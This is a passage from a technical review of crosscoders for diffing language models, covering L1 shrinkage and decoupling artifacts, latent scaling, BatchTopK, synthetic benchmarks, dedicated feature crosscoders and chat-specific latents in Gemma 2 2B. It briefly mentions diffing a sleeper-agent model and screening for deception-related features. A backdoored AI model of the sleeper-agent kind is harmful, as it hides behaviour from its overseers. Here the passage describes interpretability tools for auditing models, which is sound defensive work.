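β² ‖d′‖² Σ z(t)² − 2β Σ z(t) (d′ · y(t)) + Σ ‖y(t)‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives a closed form:

β = Σ z(t) (d′ · y(t)) / (‖d′‖² Σ z(t)²)

Researchers compute β once with the base model's activations as the target and once with the chat model's. The overall ratio is the base model's β divided by the chat model's. It should be near 0 for a latent that only the chat model has and near 1 for a latent equally present in both.

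In the shrinkage example, the chat vector has length 0.8 and the latent fires at 1. For the base model, β = (0.8 × 0.2) / 0.8² = 0.25. For the chat model, β = (0.8 × 1.0) / 0.8² = 1.25. The ratio of the base β to the chat β is 0.2, the concept's true relative strength, whereas the ratio of the decoder lengths is 0.

Minder and colleagues use a ratio because β for the base model is rarely exactly zero. Features overlap under superposition, so even a concept the base model lacks can align slightly with a feature it has.

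The overall ratio combines how strong a concept is with how often it is present. If the concept is either absent or present at one fixed strength, β equals that strength multiplied by the fraction of the latent's firings that contain the concept. A ratio of 0.2 might therefore mean that the base model always has the concept at a fifth of its strength in the chat model, or that it has the concept at full strength on a fifth of the tokens where the latent fires.

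#### Telling the two faults apart

A crosscoder splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error. A concept that Complete Shrinkage removed from the base decoder should be in the base model's error, while one that Latent Decoupling moved to other latents should be in the base model's reconstruction. Computing β with these two parts as targets gives an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio, again with the base model's value in the numerator.

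In the shrinkage example, the base reconstruction contains none of the concept and the base error contains 0.2 of it. The chat reconstruction contains 0.8 and the chat error contains 0.2. The error ratio is therefore 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, and the reconstruction ratio is 0 / 0.8 = 0.

Minder and colleagues compute the error slightly differently in their experiments. They leave the latent being tested out of the reconstruction, so its contribution remains in the error. Otherwise, a latent that fits the chat model perfectly would make the chat error zero, and the ratio would require dividing by zero. In the example, this change raises the chat error from 0.2 to 1.0 and lowers the error ratio from 1 to 0.2.

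The table applies both definitions to three concepts that all have strength 1.0 in the chat model, with a penalty weight of 0.4. In the last row, a separate base-only latent represents the concept in the base model.

| Concept | Overall ratio | Error ratio, plain | Error ratio, latent left out | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength 0.2 in the base model, shrunk to zero | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
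| Strength 1.0 in the base model, decoupled | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Part of the decoupled concept also remains in the base error, because the penalty shrinks the base-only twin too. In this example, only the reconstruction ratio distinguishes the two faults.

Minder and colleagues' main analysis counts a chat-only latent as model-specific if it has a reconstruction ratio below 0.5 and an error ratio below 0.2, with the latent left out. The shrunk concept in the table narrowly fails this test. It would pass with a base strength of 0.19, so "model-specific" means that the base model has little or none of the latent. To check the method, Minder and colleagues measured how much each rescaled latent reduced the reconstruction error in the two models, and the results agreed closely with the ratios.

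### How BatchTopK changes the incentives

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced it for single-model SAEs as a looser version of TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every token. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch instead. With a budget of 100 latents per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 100,000 highest-scoring entries and sets the rest to zero, so a complicated token might get 150 latents while a simple one gets 50.

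In a crosscoder, the score for each entry is the latent's strength multiplied by the sum of its two decoder lengths:

score = z (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖)

When training selects latents by ranking their activations across a batch, the loss contains the reconstruction errors and a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. It does not penalize activation strength or decoder vector length. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the latents active on a token no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch.

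Without the penalty, each model's part of the loss in the shrinkage example is (s − r)², so the best lengths are the true strengths, 1.0 and 0.2. The max-form score falls from 1 to 0.9. This latent is still at the edge of the chat-only range, but its score now reflects how strong the concept is in each model.

BatchTopK also discourages decoupling. When the concept appears with strength 5, the shared latent uses one place in the budget and the decoupled pair uses two. The shared latent scores 10, while each latent in the pair scores 5 and is more likely to be dropped. In the caution example, the three-latent dictionary needs one active latent on a medical passage, while the two-latent dictionary needs two. But three latents take up more of the dictionary, so limited space pushes toward the two-latent version.

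Minder and colleagues tried two other ways of ranking the latents. Scoring them by the joint length of their decoder vectors produced no more model-specific latents than the sum did. Giving each model its own budget produced more chat-only latents, as expected, but it also increased decoupling, and again no more latents passed the check. Ordinary BatchTopK favors shared latents, which prevents false differences but may also hide some real ones, a concern for later tests.

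Dumas and colleagues think other rules that directly control the number of active latents, such as TopK or JumpReLU, would probably work as well. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its strength exceeds a learned threshold.

With BatchTopK, exclusivity becomes a matter of degree. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that standard crosscoders almost never learn a decoder vector of exactly zero length for a latent. In its comparison of a Llama and a Qwen model, the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average score of only 0.89 in the sum form, where 1 means Llama alone. Researchers who use BatchTopK have to choose a cut-off or examine the most extreme latents, since there may be no separate group at the end of the scale.

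### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They tuned both to about 100 active latents per token. The training text was 100 million tokens each of web pages and chat logs. They computed the ratios for the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents on 50 million of those tokens.

By decoder norm alone, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only and 5 base-only. The L1 crosscoder therefore seemed to have found far more differences between the models.

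Latent scaling reversed this. Of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues count as a false label, compared with only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134. The L1 latents' error ratios reached only about 0.5, so the ratios above 0.6 must be mainly reconstruction ratios. This suggests that Latent Decoupling, or something that looks like it, was the more common of the two faults at that threshold. Many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as a sample of shared latents.

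The BatchTopK crosscoder also found more latents truly specific to the chat model. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, including many that missed the chat-only cut-off. In that group, 979 had both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 in the L1 group. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the counts were 301 and 13.

Shrinkage in the L1 crosscoder was worse for latents that fired often. The rank correlation between a latent's error ratio and its frequency was 0.83, while the BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such relationship. Wright and Sharkey had found a similar pattern in Pythia-70m, where the penalty mainly suppressed features that were frequent but weak. They had predicted from a simple calculation that frequency would make no difference, because a feature that fires twice as often adds twice as much to both the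 error and the penalty.

Under BatchTopK, the relative decoder norm agreed well with latent scaling. Its absolute correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. Minder and colleagues conclude that the norm is a valid proxy for chat-specificity in BatchTopK crosscoders.

The higher of these correlations is weaker evidence than it seems. Without a penalty, training chooses each decoder vector by something close to least squares, which is also how latent scaling works. If the fit were exact, the error ratio with the latent left out would be

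error ratio = (d · d′) / ‖d′‖² = cosine × ‖d‖ / ‖d′‖

A latent with a short base vector would then automatically have a low error ratio. The reconstruction ratio is a more independent test, because other latents could still contain the concept even if the base vector is short. Minder and colleagues also tested the latents by adding them to the base model's activations. Again, the decoder norm identified the influential latents under BatchTopK but not under L1.

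The two crosscoders differed in more than their sparsity rule. The L1 crosscoder's decoder vectors started with a length of 0.05 and the BatchTopK crosscoder's with a length of 1.0, which Minder and colleagues say was crucial for getting each to train properly. The BatchTopK crosscoder also reconstructed the activations better, explaining 87 to 88% of the variance on held-out text, compared with 84 to 85% for the L1 crosscoder. These differences are unlikely to account for a gap as large as 2,132 false labels versus one, particularly since both faults are expected from the loss, but they make it harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the penalty alone.

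### Repeats on other models

To check whether the faults were specific to their own training code, Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same layer of the same models. This crosscoder was much smaller, with 16,384 latents, 265 of them chat-only. Many of the chat-only latents again showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling, and the error ratios were higher than in the larger crosscoder. Others were clearly distinct from the shared latents.

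The decoupling there looks milder than in the general description. Only 17.7% of the chat-only latents fell within the range that covered the middle 95% of shared latents. Kissane and colleagues also trained without Gemma's chat template, the special tokens that mark who is speaking. Many of Minder and colleagues' chat-only latents fire mainly on those tokens, which may help explain why the smaller crosscoder found so few.

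Minder and colleagues also trained pairs of crosscoders on four more pairs of models. Two were base and chat versions of Llama 3 models. The third was Gemma 2 2B's chat model and Meditron3, a version fine-tuned on medical text. The fourth was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and Nvidia's Nemotron version, which had further reinforcement learning. The table shows how many latents appeared specific to the fine-tuned model based on their decoder norms, and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6.

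| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Meditron3 (medical) | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron (reinforcement learning) | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

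The L1 crosscoder did worst where fine-tuning seems to have changed the model least. If there are few real differences, artifacts make up a larger share of the latents that look model-specific. An auditor comparing two successive versions of a chat model would be in a similar position, so a long list of such latents from an L1 crosscoder would be especially misleading.

The zeros in the last two rows show only that BatchTopK avoided false positives, since a crosscoder that finds no fine-tuned-only latents can't mislabel any. Even when Minder and colleagues looked below the usual cut-off, they found just two latents with both ratios under 0.4 for the Nemotron pair. Either reinforcement learning added almost no new directions at that layer, or the crosscoder missed the ones it added.

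Yu and colleagues obtained a similar result with another model trained by reinforcement learning from the same DeepSeek starting point. In their three-model BatchTopK crosscoder, that model never accounted for more than half of a latent's total decoder length. Both results are consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model uses existing features, but BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents could produce the same pattern.

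The replacement also takes some tuning. The Llama 3.1 8B crosscoder needed a smaller starting length than the others, and Minder and colleagues had to start it with 1,000 active latents per token and gradually reduce them to 200 to keep latents from dying. All the repeats used models that are small by current standards, and Minder and colleagues say they can't make definitive claims about larger ones.

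Yu and colleagues and Kassem and colleagues both say they use BatchTopK because of the L1 artifacts. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, keeps latent scaling as a check on every latent that looks specific to one condition. It adds a control because a dictionary can produce apparently specific latents even when there is no systematic difference. The results count only if the real crosscoder yields at least twice as many specific latents as a null crosscoder. Latent scaling doesn't estimate how many would appear by chance, because it tests latents one at a time.

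### Similar decoder lengths can also mislead

Unequal decoder lengths can hide a shared concept, and work on cross-layer crosscoders shows that equal lengths can be misleading too. A cross-layer crosscoder compares several layers of one model rather than comparing two models. It has one list of latent strengths and a separate decoder vector for each layer, and researchers use it to look for latents that represent the same concept throughout the network.

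In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained such crosscoders on eight layers at a time in four small models. They measured in two ways how evenly each latent was spread across the layers. One measure, norm coherence, is the sum of a latent's decoder lengths divided by the longest. It is 1 if only one layer has a nonzero length and 8 if all eight lengths are equal.

Functional coherence uses the encoder instead. Researchers replace each layer's activations with zeros, one layer at a time, and measure the average relative change in the latent's strength. They then add up the changes and divide by the largest. If zeroing one layer changes a latent's strength by 80%, zeroing another changes it by 40% and zeroing any of the other six has no effect, the latent's functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.4) / 0.8 = 1.5, even though its norm coherence could be 8.

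In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, while the average functional coherence was about 2. The latents seemed to span nearly every layer when judged by their decoder norms, but on average only one or two layers determined when they fired.

A crosscoder latent can depend on one layer and still have a full set of decoder vectors. Information about a token can persist through many layers, so the decoder needs a vector at each of them to reconstruct the activations, but the encoder has to detect the information only once. The reconstruction loss doesn't reward the encoder for reading from several layers.

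To address this, Demou and colleagues built all the layers' weights from a common set of components and hid random layers from the encoder during training. In Pythia-410M, the two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, but sharing components alone did not raise it. Some latents in the new crosscoders still had high norm coherence but low functional coherence. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent that detected digits had a norm coherence of 5.8 and a functional coherence of 1.0, while one for US states and cities scored 6.7 and 6.9.

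These crosscoders already used BatchTopK, so replacing the L1 penalty does not fix the problem. The exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because each main result comes from a single training run and zeroing a whole layer gives the encoder an input that did not occur in ordinary training. Leaving one student's input empty gave unreliable strengths in Yu and colleagues' three-model crosscoders, where the two students' activations were very similar.

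Demou and colleagues treat this as a separate fault from the false chat-only latents and did not test it on pairs of models. But a two-model crosscoder's encoder also adds up its inputs, so a latent with a relative decoder norm of 0.5 could still fire almost entirely because of one model's activation.

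## Tests on synthetic data where the true differences are known

Synthetic data lets researchers measure how many true differences a crosscoder misses. Latent scaling can identify a false label, but it can't measure missed differences, because nobody has a complete list of the differences between two real language models. To make synthetic data, researchers invent a set of features, decide which of two imaginary models has each one, and generate activations from the features. They then train a crosscoder on those activations and compare its latents with the known differences.

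### A puzzle in small Claude models

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues turned to synthetic data in 2025 because they couldn't explain some of their results on real models. They had compared the base version of a small model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a helpful-only version, which was fine-tuned to assist users but not trained to refuse harmful requests. The latents specific to one model fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many fired on passages with no apparent connection, so they did little to describe what fine-tuning had changed.

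The base model and the assistant also had almost the same number of model-only latents. The interpretable ones in both sets fired in similar contexts, on examples of chatbot behaviour. One might have expected chat tuning to add more latents than it removes, and the base-only latents to concern something other than chat.

### Competition for places in the dictionary

In the synthetic version, each activation is a weighted sum of directions that the researchers chose. They also set how many features the two models share, how many belong to only one model, how often each feature appears and how strong it is. This simple setup reproduced the three clusters of relative decoder norms near 0, 0.5 and 1, as well as the spread of cosines between the two models' decoder vectors for shared latents. Rotating the two models' shared directions further apart lowered the cosines.

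Whether model-only latents fired more often depended on the size of the dictionary:

| | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive features in each model | 75 | 100 |
| True features in total | 450 | 700 |
| Latents available | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per true feature | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Did model-only latents fire more often than shared ones? | No | Yes |

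Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary, which favours shared latents even though they incur twice the L1 penalty. Suppose a latent reduces the squared error by 1.0 in each model it serves, at a penalty of 0.4 per model. Each time it fires, a shared latent has a net benefit of 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, and a model-only latent has a net benefit of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Both are worth including if the dictionary has room. Otherwise, training favours the latents with the largest total benefit, which is the net benefit per firing multiplied by the number of firings. A model-only latent therefore has to fire twice as often as a shared one to have the same total benefit.

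That accounts for a factor of two, but the gap in the Claude models was about a factor of ten. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that model-only latents also have to encode more information to be worth including in the dictionary, which would explain why they mix unrelated meanings. But merging features doesn't always help. If two equally strong features are at right angles and never appear together, a latent pointing halfway between them removes half of each one's squared error, which is no better in total than representing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other. Merging helps only if the directions overlap or the features tend to appear together. Both are likely in a real model, but the amount of mixing will depend on the features as well as on the limited space in the dictionary.

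The small dictionary may not have been short of latents, since it had 324 more than there were true features. Training probably doesn't assign one latent to each feature, because some latents die and some common features take up several, but a dictionary of 500 latents would have been a more direct test. The two set-ups also differed in both the number of true features and the number of latents.

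Real models probably have many more features than a dictionary has latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest SAEs come nowhere near capturing everything a model represents. Results on Gemma 2 2B also support the explanation that chat-specific latents compete with latents that reduce both models' errors at once. Chat-specific latents fire unusually often in a BatchTopK crosscoder, even without an L1 penalty, but in a chat-SAE or a diff-SAE they fire about as often as other latents. Neither of those SAEs has latents that reduce two models' errors at once, so this competition doesn't occur in them.

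*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* found that latents exclusive to its mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared latents, while those exclusive to its dense model fired less often. Competition alone should affect both sets of exclusive latents the same way. However, the researchers trained each model from scratch instead of fine-tuning one from the other, and their crosscoder already included a modification meant to relieve the competition.

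### Why the numbers matched

The basic synthetic data did not reproduce the equal counts. When one imaginary model had more exclusive features than the other, the crosscoder gave it proportionally more latents. Crosscoders trained on real models don't always have equal counts either. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that there was no such symmetry in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B and described in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. The larger L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on the same models had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspected a cause specific to their own models or training set-up.

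One possible explanation for the even split was the large share of chat transcripts in the training text, which might have brought out chatbot-like features in both models. Retraining on pretraining text alone reduced the number of model-only latents by about 20%, but they remained just as evenly split between the two models.

Changing how the synthetic features behaved led to more success. In the basic version, a shared feature always appeared in both models at once. In the new version, all the features came from a common pool, and each had a co-activation probability. At a probability of 1, a feature always appears in both models at once, and at 0 it appears in each model independently. The crosscoder represented features with low probabilities as latents specific to one model, with equal numbers for each model.

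Each latent has a single activation strength shared by both models, so a feature that activates on different tokens in the two models needs a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, which adds one to both counts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the example of refusal. A base model may have a feature that activates when an assistant declines a request, while the corresponding feature in the fine-tuned model also activates on the request itself.

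If this is what happened in the Claude models, many of the base-only latents are earlier versions of concepts that now appear in slightly different places, rather than concepts that fine-tuning erased. An auditor who counted additions and deletions separately would record one adjustment as two unrelated changes.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call the experiment a crude mock-up and say only that the explanation is plausible. Latent Decoupling, in which the L1 penalty splits a shared concept into two model-only latents, would also add one latent to each model's count. Neither mechanism explains why the counts are even in the Claude models and uneven in Gemma.

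### Giving shared features their own latents

If model-only latents are crowded out by shared ones, researchers can set aside part of the dictionary for what the models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with designated shared features, a group of latents whose decoder vectors must be identical in the two models and whose sparsity penalty is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents. The loss becomes

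loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λₛ × (sum of zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ over designated latents) + λ × (sum of zᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖) over all others)

where λₛ is the reduced weight. The discount is larger than the ratio of the weights suggests, because the formula counts a designated latent's decoder length once instead of twice. An ordinary shared latent with the same vectors would cost 10 to 20 times as much.

Lowering the sparsity penalty on some shared latents can help a crosscoder learn model-only latents. A latent with a low penalty can fire very often, so a few thousand of them can account for much of what the models share. The remaining latents then have less shared activity to reconstruct, and more of them can represent rare differences.

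In the Claude comparison, the model-only latents fired less often than before, and most now had a single meaning, often related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The change in frequency is weak evidence because the researchers chose the penalty to make model-only and shared latents fire about equally often. The gain in clarity is stronger evidence, but it depends on the researchers' own interpretation of the latents. The two sides remained symmetric, which suggests that competition did not cause the equal counts. Using the same design to diff a sleeper agent also produced mostly readable latents.

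The settings don't carry over well to other models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 produced too many active latents and poor reconstructions, and the researchers needed a ratio of about 0.7. They suggest this is because two separately trained networks have less in common than a model and its fine-tuned version. The latents designated as shared had matching decoder directions in the two models, as the design requires, but other latents that looked shared because their decoder lengths were similar had cosine similarities as low as −1.

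The size of the shared group varies too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares base and aligned models, reserves 6% of its dictionary for shared latents, partly to stop the crosscoder from describing shared structure with model-only latents. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% in their Delta-Crosscoder and allow more of the shared latents to be active at once. Without a known answer to check against, researchers have little basis for preferring one figure to another.

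### Reserving latents for each model

With designated shared features, training still determines which latents are model-only. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken developed to compare models with different architectures, assigns these latents in advance by dividing the dictionary into three parts. Latents in the shared part have a decoder vector for each model, as usual. Each of the other two parts belongs to one model, and its latents have their decoder vectors for the other model fixed at zero.

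Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares crosscoders to bilingual dictionaries. A standard crosscoder is like a dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides that English has no equivalent. A DFC is like a dictionary with one section for words that have a translation and separate sections for words found only in French or only in English.

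To compare Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the developers used a dictionary of 131,072 latents and reserved 5% of them (6,554) for each model. This did not make the dictionary worse by the usual measures. The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance and had similar shares of dead latents (5.0% and 5.6%).

The relative decoder norm is uninformative for exclusive latents in a DFC, because the design forces it to be 0 or 1. The number of exclusive latents is also uninformative. If two models differed in only ten features, a DFC with these settings would still reserve more than 13,000 latents for differences, and training could fill the spare ones with shared concepts. Researchers need another test to identify which latents are really exclusive.

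### The benchmark with 2,048 concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC on synthetic data with 2,048 true concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. Each concept was a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions, so the concepts had to overlap. To imitate a difference in architecture, the researchers applied a random linear transformation and a small shift to the second model's concepts. They then generated activations by switching concepts on with different probabilities, giving each active concept a random strength, and adding them up with a little noise.

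Each type of crosscoder was trained on 800 million pairs of activations, and the experiment was repeated with five random seeds. A latent counted as recovering a concept if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the true direction. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.06, so a match above 0.8 is almost impossible by chance. A latent that was labelled exclusive but matched a shared concept counted as a false positive.

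The DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too. The order of learning also supports the competition account. With 2,048 latents (one per true concept), a standard crosscoder, a crosscoder with designated shared features and a DFC all learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. The delay was shorter for the DFC, which reserves some latents for exclusive concepts.

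The benchmark omits imperfect co-activation, an important difficulty in comparing base and fine-tuned models. A shared concept always appears in both synthetic models on the same examples and with the same strength. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' experiment, features with imperfect co-activation produced matching pairs of model-only latents. The DFC's developers found mirrored latents of this kind when they tried it on base and fine-tuned models in preliminary work. Higher recall on the benchmark is good evidence that reserving places for exclusive concepts helps when those concepts are cleanly separate, but it doesn't show that a DFC would give a better diff after chat tuning.

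### Missed differences and false alarms

The developers accept the extra false positives because they think missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one. Researchers can discard a false positive later, for example by steering with the latent and finding that nothing happens, but they can't investigate a feature the dictionary never learned. Anthropic describes the DFC as a high-recall screening tool and says it is "not a silver bullet".

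The value of this trade-off depends on the number of false positives and the effort needed to check them. If one method finds 60 of the 102 exclusive concepts with 20 false positives, and another finds 80 with 120 false positives, the second is better for an auditor who can check 200 latents. An auditor who can check only 50, picked at random from those a method flags, would expect to find about 38 real differences with the first method and 20 with the second.

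Real diffs are much larger than those in the synthetic benchmark. The exclusive parts of the Llama and Qwen dictionary contained more than 9,000 latents with explanations that passed an automated test, too many to examine by hand. The developers had a Claude model flag those that seemed related to harm, using a list of concerns such as deception, censorship and violence. This was a sensible way to reduce the work, but it reintroduced some of the dependence on known risks that diffing is supposed to avoid. A feature for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour could be in the dictionary and not be flagged. An auditor needs to know the recall of the whole process, but the synthetic benchmark measures only the first stage.

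### How realistic the invented features are

In both synthetic datasets, each activation is a sum of separate directions, which is also the assumption behind the crosscoder, so the tests favour the method. A failure in these tests is stronger evidence about how the method performs on real activations than a success, because real activations are unlikely to be easier, and their features may form groups, depend on one another or not be single directions.

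*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on synthetic features with correlations of +0.4 and −0.4. When the limit on active latents was too low, the SAEs mixed correlated features together, even though the true directions were at right angles. Results were noisier but showed the same pattern when the directions overlapped. If a new chat feature usually appears alongside an old one, a crosscoder might similarly learn a latent that combines them, which would make the new feature hard to recognise in the diff.

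In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that the synthetic experiments researchers commonly use are too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. They still support using synthetic data because benchmarks on real language models are too noisy to distinguish one design from another. They propose a larger synthetic model with correlated features, superposition, and a hierarchy in which some features are more specific versions of others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version with 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 trees and the rest are outside the hierarchy.

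This benchmark reproduces several known problems with SAEs on real models, including the weak connection between good reconstruction and good latents. It also showed that one type of SAE improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features without learning the true ones, a failure that reconstruction scores alone would not have revealed. However, the benchmark only tests dictionaries for a single model. Testing diffing would require a second model in which some features are missing, some are new and some appear in different contexts.

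With real activations, researchers can be certain of the true difference only when the two models are identical. Kassem and colleagues trained their Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the latents not reserved as shared all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked specific to one model. This rules out one kind of false alarm, but the test is easy to pass because training on identical activations does not push the two decoders apart. A harder test would compare a model with a copy trained a little more on ordinary text, where the activations would differ slightly but no new behaviour should appear.

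## What crosscoders found in chat-tuned models

In the first crosscoder diff of a chat model, Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. They trained a dictionary of one million latents on the middle layer of both models. The relative decoder norms formed three groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model, together about 1% of the dictionary.

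Most of the latents specific to one model had no obvious meaning, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the few interpretable ones they describe. Some base-only latents responded to conversations with an assistant unlike the one Claude is trained to be, such as dialogues between a person and a smartphone assistant. The researchers had more success when they picked out tokens that interested them and looked at the latents active there, which often had clear meanings. But this method requires knowing which text to examine, and a diff is meant to help people who don't know that yet.

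The counts are also uncertain. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty, which later caused about two thirds of the chat-only latents on Gemma 2 2B to be mislabeled, and latent scaling did not yet exist to check for such errors. The counts also exclude the few thousand shared latents with poorly aligned decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that these were old concepts used in a new way. If so, such changes were about as common as the apparently new concepts.

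### A replication on an open model

Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers could not examine these latents. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released the trained crosscoder. The crosscoder had 16,384 latents and used the activations entering layer 14, near the middle of the network. Half of its 400 million training tokens came from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots.

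The latents fell into the same three groups, with about 225 specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and described the most interesting. The shared latents were often the easiest to understand. One fires at the end of an acronym in parentheses and makes both models more likely to close the bracket. A chat-specific latent fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies. The base-specific latents were harder to interpret, but one seemed to fire as an assistant begins to respond to an instruction.

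Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have to delete and replace the base model's outdated representations of how people and assistants talk. A commenter on their post suggests that fine-tuning might instead turn a feature on permanently, in which case the crosscoder would absorb it into the chat model's decoder bias and leave behind a latent that looks base-only. For example, the base model might represent "this is a conversation with an assistant" in some texts and the chat model in all of them. A researcher who relied on the base-only label would then wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed the concept.

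Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude base model with its helpful-only version and found that reserving some latents as shared made most of the latents exclusive to one model interpretable. These usually concerned chatbot behaviour or tool use (calling outside programs). Chat tuning would be expected to change both, so the result is useful mainly as a check on the method. The researchers also caution that such latents might reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the two models process information.

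### The chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B

The most detailed catalogue comes from the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents. To interpret a latent, they read passages at five levels of activation, from barely active to nearly the maximum, then labelled it and wrote new prompts to test the label. This is more careful than reading only the strongest examples, which can make a latent look more specific than it is.

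The paper describes 15 of the 134 latents individually. For several of them, it gives pairs of similar prompts that produce very different activations:

| The latent responds to | Prompt with a high activation | Prompt with a low activation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions, especially about the model | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
| Questions the model lacks the information to answer | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
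| Requests for a summary | An instruction to summarize a text (100.6) | An instruction to critique the same text (16.7) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |

Each number is the latent's highest strength on that prompt. Numbers are comparable within a row but not between rows, because each latent has its own scale.

The gold price example is particularly convincing because the two questions share most of their words, so a latent that detected only the topic would fire on both. The latent also fires when someone asks how the Giants played in yesterday's baseball game (46.4), but not when someone asks who the Giants are.

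The recipe latent's label may be slightly inaccurate, because the latent could be tracking length as much as detail. It activates almost as strongly when the user asks for a "lengthy" recipe (80.6) as when the user asks for a detailed one (82.2), and a request for a "super short" recipe still produces an activation of 19.9. Another latent in the catalogue responds directly to the requested length and activates most strongly when the user asks for a paragraph.

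Two latents respond to false statements by the user. One fires mostly within the user's message, while the other is more active on the special tokens around it. The catalogue also includes latents for requests with missing information, requests to rewrite something, and jokes.

Five of the 15 latents relate to refusal. Minder and colleagues tested four of these on the same set of prompts: a question about how to build a bomb, "Why are men so evil?", a statement of dislike for French people, and "Should sex hurt?" One latent fired only on the bomb question, at 75.8. Another ignored it but responded to the prompts about men (53.5) and French people (47.9), which suggests that it detects stereotypes. A third responded to all four prompts, at between 42 and 65, and seems to represent sensitive content in general. The last was strongest at 77.2 but also responded weakly to two other prompts, and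 Minder and colleagues label it as detecting harmful content. (Their summary table swaps the descriptions of this latent and the stereotype one, but the prompts show which is which.)

The fifth refusal latent fires after the model has declined a request. Its activation reached 44.8 after a refusal to insult Swiss people, and 29.1 in a conversation the researchers wrote in which the model refuses to say where Paris is. That question is harmless, so the latent must be responding to the refusal itself.

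These latents are compatible with the single direction that controls refusal in chat models, since several latents could detect different reasons to refuse and all feed into it. But the catalogue shows only when each latent fires, so it can't establish this connection.

The L1 crosscoder trained on the same models also had some readable latents, including one for questions about Gemma itself and one for requests beyond the model's knowledge. The BatchTopK crosscoder has close counterparts to both, so they are less likely to be accidents of one training run. But the readable L1 latents would have been hard to find by starting with the most chat-specific latents and working down. Minder and colleagues list five, which ranked between 1,963rd and 3,143rd of the 3,176 chat-only latents by relative decoder norm.

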